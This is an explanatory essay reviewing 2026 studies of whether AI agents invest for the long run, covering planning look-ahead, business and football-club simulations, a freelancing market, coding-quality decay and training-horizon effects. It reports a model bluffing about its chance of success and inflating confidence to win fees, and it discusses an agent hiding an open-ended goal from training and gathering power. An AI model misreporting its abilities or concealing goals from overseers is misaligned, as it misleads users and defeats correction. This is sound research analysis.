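For example, in a task of 13 steps with a look-ahead of two steps and a largest reward of 1, the path has four forks, three steps apart. At each fork the agent chooses between an investment and a decoy. Neither gives any reward for the first two steps. On the third step the investment gives a reward of 1 and the decoy gives nothing, and both lead to the next fork. The agent sees two zeros for each option, so it breaks the tie by how good each action looks on the surface, and the proof assumes that the decoy looks better. The agent therefore chooses the decoy, and by the time the reward comes into view, it has already passed the fork. It does this at all four forks and collects 0, while the best plan collects 4. With a look-ahead of three steps, it would have collected all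 four rewards.

The loss grows with the length of the task and shrinks as the agent looks further ahead. In a task of 121 steps, the formula gives a loss of 40 for an agent that looks two steps ahead, 20 for one that looks five ahead and 10 for one that looks eleven ahead.

This proof describes a worst case, in which every reward is one step out of view and the wrong option always looks better at first. An agent that chose at random at each fork would lose two rewards on average instead of four, and one whose first impressions favoured investment would lose none. A language model's first impressions come largely from training. If training mostly rewarded quick results, the model will tend to choose the quick option when planning can't separate the two, so even in this proof the loss depends partly on what the agent learned to prefer.

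Wang, Wu and colleagues also tested look-ahead by changing only how an agent chose its actions, keeping the model, the surrounding software and the evaluation signal the same. The agent answered questions by moving through a network of linked facts. When it picked the best-looking next step, it walked into a trap on its first move in 55.6% of cases and recovered from its first error only 5.4% of the time. The trap rate was 71.9% when the agent kept several candidate paths open and 23.6% when it used a simple look-ahead.

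The paper's method, FLARE, simulates possible futures three steps ahead, uses the results to revise its estimate of the first action, takes that action and then plans again. It fell into the trap 17.8% of the time and recovered from 29.7% of first errors. On the question set with the lowest scores, average accuracy was 59.8% for step-by-step choice and 71.8% for FLARE.

This is good evidence that planning can be the bottleneck, because results improved while the goal stayed fixed. But finding a route to a fact is not much like building a skill, and the models tested, versions of Llama and GPT-4o, are old by now. Agents may also be able to learn to plan during training. In a simulated household where agents complete chores, FLARE succeeded 77.8% of the time, and a model trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting succeeded 77.4% of the time without FLARE's explicit search.

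### Four simulations with a fixed long-run goal

Four simulations come closer to investment. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) has agents run a start-up that takes on contracts, assigns staff to them and pays monthly salaries. In *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), the agent runs a company that sells software subscriptions, setting its prices, advertising and development budgets. *FM-Bench* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) puts agents in charge of a football club, where they trade players, negotiate contracts and pay for facilities and a youth academy. *SidConArena* (Feng, Chen and He, 2026) adapts a board game in which players trade resources, convert them into more valuable ones and bid for long-term assets.

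| Simulation | Length | What the score counts | Models | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YC-Bench | One simulated year | Company funds at the end, starting from $200,000 | 12 | Claude Opus 4.6 averaged $1.27 million and GLM-5 $1.21 million; GPT-5.4 also passed $1 million; seven models averaged less than they started with |
| CEO-Bench | 500 simulated days | Cash at the end, starting from $1 million | 16 | Best runs: Claude Fable 5 $12.6 million, GPT-5.6 Sol $11.3 million, Claude Opus 4.8 $2.4 million; the other 13 models never finished above $1 million |
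| FM-Bench | 20 seasons | League results, growth in the club's value and the squad's value | 15 | Claude Fable 5 scored 90.9 and Kimi K2.6 88.5; the lowest was Claude Haiku 4.5 at 36.9 |
| SidConArena | One game | Value of all holdings at the end, with no discounting | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 3 Flash and others | GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash did best; GPT-4o-mini did much worse |

The first three sets of scores date from between April and August 2026, and newer models would probably do better.

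A strong SidConArena player buys productive assets early, lets them compound and turns to scoring late. Feng and colleagues describe a game in which an agent made a defensible decision on every turn, saving resources and keeping a balanced stock, but got its productive assets too late and had little to score with at the end. They present the game as representative but do not say how often this happened.

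Feng and colleagues also found that agents sometimes overpaid for Ships, the currency for bidding on long-term assets. GPT-4o-mini, for example, gave up resources with a listed value of 3 for a single Ship with a listed value of 1. They class this as a valuation error, and it may well be one, but a player who overpays for the means to buy long-term assets isn't obviously neglecting the future.

In YC-Bench, the main investment is building trust with clients. Completing a client's tasks builds trust, which cuts the work on that client's later tasks by up to half and gives access to better-paid ones. It also slightly lowers trust with every other client, so spreading work across many clients undoes some of the trust gained. The three best models concentrated on one or two clients early, and by the second or third month they had moved well ahead of the rest. Models that took work from everyone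 never got the reduction in work, and their payroll, which rises with each completed task, hurt their results.

These three were also the only models that consistently finished above their starting capital, though two others made a profit on average. Investment does not explain the whole gap. About a third of the clients were dishonest and inflated the work after the agent accepted a task, and agents' failure to spot them caused 47% of bankruptcies.

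### Stopping in time

A good planner with the right objective also stops investing when there is no time left to collect the returns, as the agent in the ten-round example did when it stopped training after three rounds. In FM-Bench, Wang, Gao and colleagues measured this by counting how often each model spent on facilities and the youth academy, which take years to pay off, and comparing the last four seasons with the fifteen before them. Claude Fable 5 cut these investments from 2.4 a season to 0.8. Gemini 3.5 Flash raised them from 2.4 to 3.3 and was still building facilities in year 19.

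Across the 15 models, those that cut back more near the end tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of −0.58 (−1 would be a perfect inverse match). The correlation was weaker, at about −0.3, within each of the three simulated worlds. Total spending on facilities did not correlate with the score, so the timing of investment mattered rather than the total.

The best models in FM-Bench behaved much as a competent agent with a 20-season objective should. Claude Fable 5 got within 5% of the score of a script that could read hidden information, such as the players' true ability. It also began renewing contracts a median of 18 months before they expired, compared with 10 months for Claude Opus 4.8.

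Early results poorly predicted which models would finish well. In one of the three worlds, the ranking after five seasons correlated only 0.19 with the final ranking. DeepSeek V4 Pro led after five seasons and again after ten, but finished twelfth. A company choosing a manager by its score after five seasons, the kind of proxy online platforms rely on, would have picked the wrong model.

### When a shorter task doesn't help

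If agents failed only because they could not see far enough ahead, a shorter task should be easier. Chen, Narasimhan and Liu cut their simulation from 500 days to 50 and told the agents to maximise cash over that period. No model they tested finished with more cash than it started with. They conclude that most models coordinate decisions poorly even when pursuing a short-term goal.

The result is evidence against a pure planning-horizon explanation, though the test is imperfect. The company starts without customers, so it has to spend before it earns, and 50 days leaves little time to earn the money back. An agent could therefore finish below $1 million either by investing too much or by managing badly.

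A script with fixed rules also beat every model over the full 500 days, with $15.8 million. It kept prices constant, concentrated advertising and development on a few groups of customers and adjusted server capacity to recent use, without looking ahead. But Chen, Narasimhan and Liu picked it as the best of many variants they had tried in the simulator, so it benefited from trial runs that the agents never had. The models may have done worse because they lacked knowledge of this particular market, which looking further ahead would not have given them.

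Scores also varied widely between runs of the same model with the same goal. GPT-5.6 Sol made $11.3 million in one run and went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two. Its planning ability and its objective were presumably the same each time.

### Writing the right plan and not following it

In several cases an agent worked out the right long-run plan but did not follow it. Claude Opus 4.8 played FM-Bench in a shared league against the other models. In year 10 it noted that it should spend its idle cash on better players. In year 19 it noted that the score discounted its reserves and that it should put them into young players. It finished with about 2,100 million credits unspent. Wang, Gao and colleagues call this a knowing-doing gap.

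YC-Bench (He et al.) found the same thing. On its seventh turn, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote down a correct formula for checking whether it could finish a task on time, along with a rule to take one task at a time. On the next turn it accepted four tasks without inspecting any of them. Over the whole run it averaged about seven tasks at once, and it went bankrupt in two of its three runs. Grok 4.20 noted that it had a month of money left. With six days left, it took on a task from a client whose tasks it had failed every time.

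These agents had seen far enough ahead, so a longer planning horizon would not obviously have helped them. One possible cause is the *harness*, the software around a model that runs its actions, manages its memory and controls what it sees at each step. In FM-Bench, for example, every decision starts a fresh conversation, and only the agent's own notebook carries its intentions forward.

Changing the harness can change results greatly even when the model and the goal stay the same. When He and colleagues let GPT-5.4 Mini see its last 30 turns instead of its last 20, its final funds more than doubled, but results got worse when it saw still more turns. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse in CEO-Bench when they ran inside their makers' coding tools, where they took far fewer actions per simulated day. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks,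 lists as an open problem how much of the ability lies in the model and how much in the harness.

The instructions can also be at fault. In YC-Bench, He and colleagues told every agent to run several tasks at once when possible. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a rule of its own that contradicted this, but it followed the instruction. The same prompt told agents to maximise "funds and prestige", while the score counted only funds. Some of what looks like bad planning in YC-Bench may therefore be agents following a slightly wrong objective.

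### A two-round test that separates forecasts from goals

Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, used a much smaller task in which they could compare an agent's behaviour with the mathematically best choice. In each of two rounds, a user has a task and can either do it herself or pay the agent 0.10 to try. The agent learns privately whether its chance of success is 85% or 15%, and reports one of those two numbers. The user sees whether the agent succeeds only if she hires it. The prompt told the agent to maximise

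w × (fee in round one) + (1 − w) × (fee in round two)

where w is the weight on the present.

The investment here is in reputation. An honest report on a hard task usually costs the agent today's fee but protects its chance of getting tomorrow's. Suppose the user trusts the agent now but would stop hiring it after one failure. A bluff then earns w times the fee for certain, and with probability 0.85 it loses 1 − w times the fee. Bluffing pays if

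w > 0.85 × (1 − w)

which means w must be above about 0.46. If the agent's reputation is strong enough to survive a failure, bluffing pays at any weight.

Arghal and colleagues put the language model gpt-oss-120b in the agent's role 4,000 times, with different weights and different levels of trust. It bluffed on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. Above the 0.46 threshold for the weight, its bluffing rate was 12 percentage points higher where its reputation was fragile and 16 points higher where it was strong. The model therefore responded to how much the objective counted the future, but it did so even where its reputation was strong and bluffing was always worthwhile.

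When the best strategy was to bluff every time, the agent bluffed only 72% of the time, protecting its reputation more than the objective warranted. It estimated a 68% chance that the user would hire it after a confident report, when she was certain to. When her trust was not at risk, it expected to earn less than half of the next fee. Planning errors can therefore produce too much investment as well as too little. The user gained from this error because the agent's interest in fees conflicted with her interest in honest reports.

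Before choosing a report, the agent in this study had to write down the payoff it expected from each one in each round. When the totals for the two reports differed, it chose the report with the higher total 95.2% of the time. Its actions followed from its forecasts and the stated objective, but the forecasts were wrong. This is the clearest case among these studies of an agent that has the right objective and plans badly.

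The agent also distorted its reports on real tasks. Arghal and colleagues gave it multiple-choice maths questions and had it judge its chance of being right. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 9.6 percentage points when they simply asked for it, and by 19.2 points inside the game. The gap in confidence between its right and wrong answers shrank from 0.285 to 0.139, which made its reports less informative for the user. But the study covers only one model and two rounds, with the payoffs spelled out in the prompt, so it provides little evidence about running a company that has to survive for 500 days.

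### Short-sighted planning or a short-sighted objective

An agent told to maximise cash on day 500 may not pursue that goal, because training also shapes what an agent pursues, and most training tasks end within hours. A model that has learned to finish its current task may treat each simulated week as a separate task. It would then hoard cash, accept whatever contract is available and put off renewals, and its score would suffer just as it would if the model could not plan beyond the week. In the ten-round example, the agent with a three-round look-ahead and the agent with a three-round objective produced identical records.

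Comparing models doesn't settle whether poor planning is the cause either. Feng and colleagues found that stronger models generally did better in SidConArena, as expected if planning ability were the constraint. In FM-Bench, though, a model's size, price and maker did not predict its rank, and in YC-Bench Gemini 3 Flash finished ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Where stronger models do win, they also had different training, which may have rewarded longer tasks, so their higher scores could come from better planning or from a learned objective with a longer time horizon.

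One way to distinguish poor planning from a short objective is to do the planning for the agent. Suppose both agents in the ten-round example received the correct totals, 2.92 for training three times and 2.00 for never training. The agent with a short look-ahead and a ten-round objective would train, because it now has the totals it could not work out. The agent whose objective stops at three rounds would have no reason to change, because the extra income arrives in rounds it does not count. Feng and colleagues similarly propose that future work give agents a tool that calculates what resources are worth.

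Claude Opus 4.8's behavior came close to being this kind of test. It had the correct plan in its notes and still kept the cash, which is hard to explain by a lack of foresight. A learned preference for safe, familiar actions would explain it, and so would a failure to carry an intention from one decision to the next. If the booking company's coding agent notes that a module needs untangling and then patches the symptom anyway, a longer look-ahead will not help. The company would have to check whether the agent invests more when its instructions or rewards change.

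## Does changing the objective change how much agents invest?

The simulations in the previous section compared models under one fixed goal. To test whether the objective matters, researchers have to keep the agent the same, change what it is rewarded for, and measure whether it invests more or less. Few have done this with language models. AI-Work, the simulated job market that the ten-round example takes its training rule from, comes closest.

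### Work or train

Chiu and colleagues based AI-Work on freelancing sites such as Upwork. Language-model agents compete for four types of short job over 100 rounds. Up to 16 jobs appear each round, with posted budgets of roughly $4 to $10. Each round, an agent can either bid a price on up to five jobs or train one of its four skills and earn nothing.

Every agent starts with a skill of 0.4 out of 1 in each type of job. Skill is hidden from everyone, including the agent, but the agent's reputation in each type of job is public. The platform updates that reputation whenever the agent finishes a job or trains, because training ends with a public test. Under the standard settings, once an agent has a record, its reputation is one third its latest result, one third its earlier results, and one third the recent average for everyone doing that type of job.

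Clients rank the bidders, with a little random noise, by

score = reputation^0.6 × (budget / bid)^0.4

The platform then matches jobs to agents using a standard procedure based on both sides' rankings, with at most three jobs per agent. Under a flat fee, an agent receives its bid however well it does the job. Under performance pay, it receives its bid multiplied by the quality of the work, which stays close to the agent's skill.

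In the first section, the flat-fee agent never trained because it never lost a job over poor work. In AI-Work, even agents on a flat fee have a reason to train, because clients see their record. Suppose an agent's skill and reputation are both 0.4, and so is the market average. A round of training raises its skill to 0.46, and its reputation eventually settles at 0.44. By the formula, it can then charge 15% more and keep the same score. If its rivals don't change, the extra income makes up for the lost round in about seven rounds. Under performance pay, the agent also keeps 46% of its bid instead of 40%, which raises its income by another 15%, so it makes up for the lost round in just over three. A far-sighted agent would train early on under either rule, and performance pay should lead it to train somewhat longer.

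Chiu and colleagues told every agent to maximise its total earnings. They also told agents that the game had a 1% chance of ending each round, although it always ran for 100 rounds. A constant 1% chance of ending works like a discount factor of 0.99, which gives an effective horizon of 100 rounds. The experiment therefore varies what the objective counts but not its horizon. Some agents may still have misjudged the horizon. One wrote in its reasoning that if the game could end soon, immediate cash was better than a round of training that paid off slowly.

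### Paying for quality

In the main experiment, performance pay led agents to train more as the game went on. Chiu and colleagues then repeated the comparison in the standard market and nine variants of it, with five runs of each. The variants changed such things as the clients' scoring formula, how long reputations last and whether training always works. They also compared sealed bids with open bidding, where agents see the previous round's winning prices. These are the averages over all ten markets:

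| Market rule | Rounds spent training | Training in the last ten rounds | Clients' utility | Late winning bids, as a share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee, sealed bids | 19.3% | 19.7% | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| Performance pay | 23.7% | 21.1% | 0.66 | not reported |
| Open bids | 19.4% | 18.0% | not reported | 0.61 |

The effect of performance pay on training was the least robust finding. Over the whole game, training rose in eight of the ten markets. In the last ten rounds, which Chiu and colleagues used for their check, it rose in four, fell in three and stayed the same in three. They suggest that performance pay adds less where reputations last longer, because training there already benefits agents through later bids. The calculation above is consistent with this.

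Clients, by contrast, did better under performance pay in every market. Extra training can't be the main reason, because in two markets agents trained less under performance pay and clients' utility still roughly doubled. Part of the gain may come from clients paying less for poor work.

Open bidding lowered late prices in all ten markets, as agents undercut one another. It also reduced training in the main experiment, but not in the repeats, where average training barely changed and training in the standard market rose from 17.9% of rounds to 25.0%. Economic reasoning gives no firm prediction, because a price war reduces both the future income that training would raise and the income an agent gives up by training now.

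### The top earners hardly trained

A separate comparison put eight language models, all from 2025, in the same market with flat fees.

| Model | Average earnings | Rounds spent training | Reputation in its best skill, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | $727 | 2.9% | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | $703 | 1.9% | 4.4 |
| GLM-4.5 | $649 | 5.6% | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | $587 | 10.9% | 4.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $494 | 13.0% | 4.5 |
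| DeepSeek 3.1 | $458 | 6.0% | 4.4 |
| Kimi K2 | $443 | 12.0% | 4.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | $212 | 0.0% | 3.9 |

The two top earners trained in under 3% of rounds, but their best reputations were as good as those of models that trained in 12% or 13% of rounds. They became skilled while rarely choosing to train, so their low training rates don't show that they were short-sighted.

Agents in AI-Work can improve their skills in two ways without choosing to train. First, each job an agent completes has a 10% chance of improving the skill it used. An agent that always worked at its limit of three jobs could expect up to about 30 improvements over the game, enough to raise one skill from 0.4 to about 0.97. Second, an agent that bids and wins nothing gets a free round of training in the skill its first-choice job needed, which Chiu and colleagues meant to represent learning from rejection. This free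 training makes the training option nearly redundant, because an agent that wants to improve a skill can bid a high price for a job that uses it and either earn that price or train anyway.

The share of rounds an agent spends training is therefore a poor measure of how much it invests, and a low share is not evidence of a mistake. Across the eight models, the rank correlation between training and earnings is about −0.2, too weak to indicate a relationship with so few models. GPT-OSS-120B got ahead by bidding low. Its winning bids averaged 55% of the posted budget, and 93% of its bids succeeded. Earnings also varied widely between runs, with a margin of about ±$330 for GPT-5.

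### Recessions and a prompt that asks for a plan

A change in the market can also make investment cheaper without changing the objective. Chiu and colleagues added three recessions of ten rounds each, during which budgets fell to $1 and few jobs appeared. Agents with a planning prompt trained in 8.9% of normal rounds and 25.3% of recession rounds. For agents with ReAct, a simpler prompt that asks a model to think briefly and then act, the share rose from 2.3% to 14.0%. In their recorded reasoning, the agents with the planning prompt treated recessions as a time to invest.

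The difference is in the expected direction, but the margins of error overlap. Under the experiment's settings, work was worth about $9 per agent in a normal round and about 16 cents in a recession, so an agent that trained during a recession gave up almost no earnings. Agents still had little reason to choose training, because with ten agents and fewer than two jobs in a typical round, most bidders won nothing and got the training for free.

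The planning prompt raised agents' income without raising their visible investment. It instructs the agent to assess its own skills, study its competitors and set out a long-term plan, including whether to invest in training or go for immediate revenue. In markets of 16 agents, where every language-model agent ran on GPT-5, agents with the prompt won 14.3% of the market each, compared with 9.7% for agents told only to reason step by step and 9.3% for ReAct agents. The agents with the planning prompt also trained the least, in 7.1% of rounds, compared with 13.9% for step-by-step reasoning and 9.2% for ReAct.

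Chiu and colleagues tested the three parts of the prompt separately. Versions with the planning part averaged 13.9% of the market, and versions without it averaged 11.1%. The self-assessment part made a larger difference, 14.8% against 10.2%. In an appendix, they write that an agent reasoning only one round ahead will bid too often and train too little, and that their ablations (tests that remove one part at a time) show this pattern. But the ablation results cover only market share, not how often each version trained, so they can't show which versions bid too much.

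How often agents trained depended heavily on how the prompt told them to reason, even when their goal stayed the same. In a control experiment, agents told to list their options and then commit without second-guessing trained in 1.8% of rounds, compared with 9.6% for agents told to reason step by step. The two groups won almost the same market share, 3.3% and 3.6%, so how often an agent trained mattered little to its success in this market.

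### Giving an agent a future

AI-Work's agents keep their skills, their reputations and their last round of reasoning for the whole game, whereas a coding agent that starts each job with an empty memory and no track record has nothing to build up. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, argues that what an agent keeps sets its discount factor, defined as the fraction of its future payoff that depends on its current identity surviving. On this account, the discount factor is a property of the software around a model, not of the model itself. Keeping the agent's memory, account and record raises it, and wiping them sets it to zero.

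Su gives a formula for how high the factor must be. The client pays a bonus w for each success it verifies, and if it catches a failure it stops paying bonuses for good. The agent can work hard or slack. Hard work is worthwhile if

δ ≥ (Δc − w·s·Δp) / (w·s·p − c)

where s is the chance that the client checks the result, p and c are the slacker's chance of success and cost of effort, and Δp and Δc are what hard work adds to each. For example, take a bonus of 1 and an 80% chance of checking. A slacker succeeds half the time at a cost of 0.1, and a hard worker succeeds 80% of the time at a cost of 0.4. The formula gives a threshold of 0.2.

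That threshold is too low, because the proof assumes that slacking always ends the relationship and hard work never does. In the example, an agent that slacks still succeeds half the time, and one that works hard fails one time in five and may lose its bonuses as a result. Allowing for both raises the threshold to about 0.56. Continuity still supports effort, but an agent needs more of it than Su's formula gives.

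Su also tested real models on 60 short office tasks, such as finding a common slot in several calendars. Each task ran with two prompts at two resource levels, for 240 runs in total. The neutral prompt only set the task, while the other added that "your bonus and continued employment depend on demonstrating success". At the lower resource level, a small model had one attempt at each task. At the higher level, a larger model with a bigger thinking budget handled the more valuable tasks, and every task got an outside check and a second try after a failure.

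The incentive wording had no detectable effect. The small model succeeded on 90% of tasks with the neutral prompt and 86.7% with the incentive prompt, a difference of two tasks (p = 0.62). The extra resources raised success to 100% with either prompt, including on scheduling, the hardest type of task, where it had been 60%. They also made the overall cost, weighted by token prices, 4.8 times higher.

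This result is weak evidence that objectives don't matter. The small model nearly always solved most of the tasks, so the wording could have made a difference on only about 15. The threat was also empty, since each run was a separate task and no bonus or employment followed. By Su's own argument, an agent with no future should ignore it. The resources made a difference because a stronger model with a second try is more capable, which would be true even if the agent had no incentives. Instructions about payoffs can work when the agent has a real choice. In the two-round reputation game described earlier, gpt-oss-120b bluffed more often when its prompt put more weight on the present.

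Su's long-run results come from a simulation of 3,000 tasks in which the agent is a set of equations. The full system, with a persistent identity, performance reviews and earned permissions, got 16.67 units of value per unit of cost, while an agent with a fixed prompt got 7.09. Su's assumptions largely determined the effect of continuity on effort. Su set the discount factors by hand, at 0.5 for the full system and between 0 and 0.2 for the three alternatives, and set effort to fade in the alternatives with time constants of 60, 120 and 400 tasks. Those constants imply half-lives of 42, 83 and 277 tasks, close to the 41.5, 79.6 and 298.6 that the simulation reports. Only the full system's agent is rewarded for effort itself, and that reward alone would lead it to choose an effort level of 0.3, more than half of its 0.556 average.

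Su then removed only continuity from the full system, and value per unit of cost went from 16.67 to 16.66. The bonuses were already large enough to keep the agent working, so continuity added no further incentive. Su reports the result as "a boundary case" and not as support for the theorem. In a further test, continuity raised effort by 2.2% when the client checked little and by 4.8% when it checked more, although the theorem predicts that continuity matters most when checking is weak. Su names a run with weak checking and small bonuses as the most important follow-up.

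It is still plausible that a designer can lengthen an agent's horizon by letting it keep its memory and record, and researchers could test this at little expense. They could run AI-Work with the same models and pay, but have half the agents lose their reputation and notes every ten rounds. If Su is right, those agents should train less. Su accepts that lengthening horizons this way revives the worry behind using short horizons as a safeguard. The proposed answer is to keep the agent's early permissions low and make resets easy.

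### Learning a contract by trial and error

An agent can also learn by trial and error which behavior earns a reward. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, Sreenivas and Larson (2026) studied an agent that answers test questions for a client. The agent chooses which of two language models to use and how many tokens to spend on each question, and it pays for the tokens. The client sees only the accuracy and pays the agent a share α of the value of that accuracy.

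Accuracy rises with tokens and then levels off, so Sreenivas and Larson could work out the agent's most profitable choice:

tokens = b + (1/k) × ln(αMk / c)

M is the highest accuracy the model can reach, k is how quickly it gets there, c is the price of a token, and b is the number of tokens the model uses before it produces any correct answers. A larger share makes it worth buying more tokens and, at some point, switching to the stronger model. For two small Llama models on a set of maths problems, that switch comes at a share of about 37%, where accuracy jumps from about 47% to about 70% by the fitted formulas.

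The learner in their experiment was a bandit algorithm, which tries the available options, tracks the payoff from each and gradually favours the better ones. It trained for 2,000 rounds of 16 questions. In the Llama pairing, it learned to switch at a share of 41%. Sreenivas and Larson tested ten pairings where the theory predicts a switch, using maths and general-knowledge questions, and the learned switch point was within 16% of the predicted one in all ten. They helped the algorithm by building the shape of the predicted payoff into its inputs, though a plainer version reached similar results more slowly.

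They also gave the decision to three larger language models, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 35B and DeepSeek R1 70B. Each received the profit goal, the prices and a record of its last 20 decisions, but was not trained on the reward. All three chose the stronger model more often as their share rose, but they used fewer tokens than was most profitable and stopped using more once their share passed the switching point.

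So agents that learned from the reward came closer to the best response than agents that only read about it. A designer can state a goal in a system prompt without getting the behaviour the goal calls for. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the bandit had 2,000 rounds and a short list of options, while the language models had 220 rounds and could choose any number of tokens in the allowed range. The experiment also doesn't test horizons. Tokens affect the reward in the round in which the agent buys them, so an agent with a discount factor of zero would do just as well.

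### Extending its own code

A coding agent's early choices can create extra work later. Most benchmarks don't measure that work because they set each task only once. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has 36 programming problems, each with three to eight stages. At each stage the agent receives a new specification and has to extend the code it wrote before. One problem first asks for a tool that searches Python files. The next stage adds JavaScript and C++, and the last adds three more languages. An agent that builds a general parser at the start avoids having to rewrite hard-coded Python rules later.

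Orlanski and colleagues measured two kinds of decline in the code. *Verbosity* is the share of lines that are copies of other lines or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. *Structural erosion* is the share of a program's complexity that sits in overgrown functions. Each function gets a weight,

weight = complexity × √(lines of code)

where complexity counts the independent paths through the function, and a function counts as overgrown if its complexity is above 10.

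Suppose a program has one function with 100 lines and a complexity of 20, and ten small functions, each with 16 lines and a complexity of 4. The large function has a weight of 200 and the small ones have a combined weight of 160, so erosion is 56%. If the agent adds a feature by extending the large function to 144 lines and a complexity of 25, erosion rises to 65%. If it puts the feature in a new function with 16 lines and a complexity of 5, erosion falls to 53%. Both versions would get the same results on tests that check only the program's output.

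Orlanski and colleagues ran 15 models, each through its maker's own coding tool where one existed. Erosion rose during a problem in 77% of runs, and verbosity rose in 75.5%. The agents' code was twice as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose as the code in 473 open-source Python projects, and both measures grew several times faster than they had over those projects' histories. Some of that gap may reflect selection, since public projects that last long enough to study are probably better maintained than most human code. The average cost of a stage more than doubled from the start of a problem to the end, although a larger program and harder requests would also raise it.

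The newest models in the study, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, have since had successors, so the scores are out of date, and the differences between models are more informative. Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5 passed the core tests in nearly the same share of stages, 65.8% and 66.8%, but average erosion was 76% for Opus and 49% for GPT. Erosion had fallen with each of OpenAI's main releases, from 73% for GPT 5.2 Codex, but had risen slightly for Claude Opus, from 70% in version 4.5. Evidently, a model's ability to pass the tests doesn't determine how it writes the code. The developers may have rewarded different things during training, and the models could also differ in design skills that the core tests don't measure.

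Instructions helped only partly. The standard prompt told agents only to solve the problem and keep track of dependencies. When Orlanski and colleagues also asked for good code, the first version of the program was up to 34.8% less verbose. They report the largest cut in initial erosion as a third in one place and 62.3% in another. But the code then declined at the same rate as under the standard prompt, by about 1.3 percentage points per stage. The quality prompts also raised the cost of each stage by 12.1% on average and lowered correctness by 2.3 points.

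This pattern is consistent with agents neglecting whatever their objective leaves out, but also with agents planning badly. At each stage, the agent starts in a fresh environment with no memory of having written the code, and sees only the current request. In Su's terms, its discount factor is close to zero. Asking for clean code gives the agent a reason to write better code in the current stage, which would improve the starting point, but no reason to prepare for later stages. Researchers could distinguish this explanation from bad planning by telling agents how many extensions are coming and that only the final program counts. If code quality still declined, bad planning would be the more likely cause.

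SlopCodeBench varies agents' instructions but not their training reward, so it can't show whether training them to pass tests caused this behaviour. Some benchmarks now grade more than whether code passes tests. FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades a change on whether a project's maintainer would merge it. If an AI firm trained agents on a score like that, an hour spent untangling the booking site's module could raise an agent's score immediately. The size of the increase would depend on the maintainer, who, like the overseer in MONA, has to judge in advance how much the work will help with next year's upkeep.

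## Does a short-horizon objective produce a short-horizon agent?

Defenders of short horizons expect that an agent trained on short tasks will not gather power for later use, while people who worry about underinvestment expect that it will not tidy up code for later use. Both groups assume that the agent's horizon will match the horizon of its training reward. If it doesn't, short training is both less protective and less harmful than they expect.

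The assumption can fail because a training reward only strengthens or weakens behaviour that occurs during training and doesn't directly set the model's goal. Suppose the booking company's coding agent was rewarded in training when tests passed. It could have learned to aim for passing tests or for software that works for years. The two goals would look alike during training unless aiming for long-lasting software reduced the agent's reward.

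### Habits from human text and goals without a deadline

Language models first learn to predict text written by people, who save, study and repair things. A model can therefore know how a far-sighted person behaves before it receives any reward, and training on short tasks may leave that knowledge and the matching habits in place. The model may also imitate short-sighted behavior, since people put things off too. The evidence that models acquire habits this way is indirect. *Utility Engineering* (2025), which measures language models' preferences by making them choose between pairs of outcomes, found that the larger the models, the more similar their preferences. It suggests that the models learned these preferences from overlapping training text.

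An agent trained on a short-horizon objective may also learn an open-ended goal if training favours simple goals. "Write good patches" is a shorter goal than "write good patches until this task ends, and then stop caring". Training penalises an agent that gives up reward now for results after the task, so the open-ended goal survives only where both goals call for the same actions. They usually do when tasks are isolated from one another. They would less often if agents trained on a shared codebase, because an agent that stopped to help the next one would finish less of its own work. An agent that understood its training could also hide an open-ended goal and pursue reward for now, so that training left the goal unchanged. The strength of this argument depends on which goals are simple for neural networks to learn, which is hard to know in advance.

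An agent that wants only the reward for its current task might still look far ahead. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, considers rewards that somebody, perhaps a much more capable AI, computes and hands out long after the agent acted. If the agent cares about such rewards, it has a reason to please people or machines that don't exist yet.

### Selection across episodes

There is an experiment on a further route, through learning that spans many episodes. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, built a small game to detect whether a learner gives up present reward for later reward. In each round the learner either cooperates or defects, and its reward also depends on what it did in the round before:

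| Previous round | Reward if it defects now | Reward if it cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| It defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| It cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the learner's reward by 0.5 in the current round and raises it by 1 in the next, so it is an investment. It is worthwhile only if the learner's discount factor is above 0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, so the learner should always defect, even though this earns −0.5 a round and always cooperating would earn 0. They counted defecting as correct because they were testing whether a learner meant to be myopic stayed that way.

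Simple learners almost always stayed myopic. The researchers then added an outer loop called *population-based training*, which runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. The individual learners still had a discount factor of zero, but in large populations they often cooperated.

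This happens because each learner's earlier choices affect its later rewards. A learner that cooperates in 90% of rounds averages −0.05 a round, while one that cooperates in 10% averages −0.45, so the outer loop replaces the second with a copy of the first. No part of the system has to predict a future reward. Larger populations made cooperation more common because they are more likely to contain an exceptional cooperator. Shorter intervals also made it more common by letting the outer loop copy more often.

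A learner without any outer loop could fail too. Krueger and colleagues tried Q-learning, again with a discount factor of zero, and in three of five runs it kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. Because such a learner mostly repeats its last action, its estimate for cooperating comes largely from rounds that followed cooperation, where the reward is 0, and its estimate for defecting comes largely from rounds that followed defection, where the reward is −0.5. Its estimates therefore favor cooperating, although the higher reward comes from its previous choice and not its present one.

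Their remedy, *context swapping*, moves the learners between copies of the game so that each learner's investment benefits whichever one arrives next. If the 90% cooperator and the 10% cooperator swap places every round, the first averages −0.85 and the second 0.35, so the outer loop now copies the defector. In the small games, swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the simple learners' level, though it stayed as high as 20% in some small populations.

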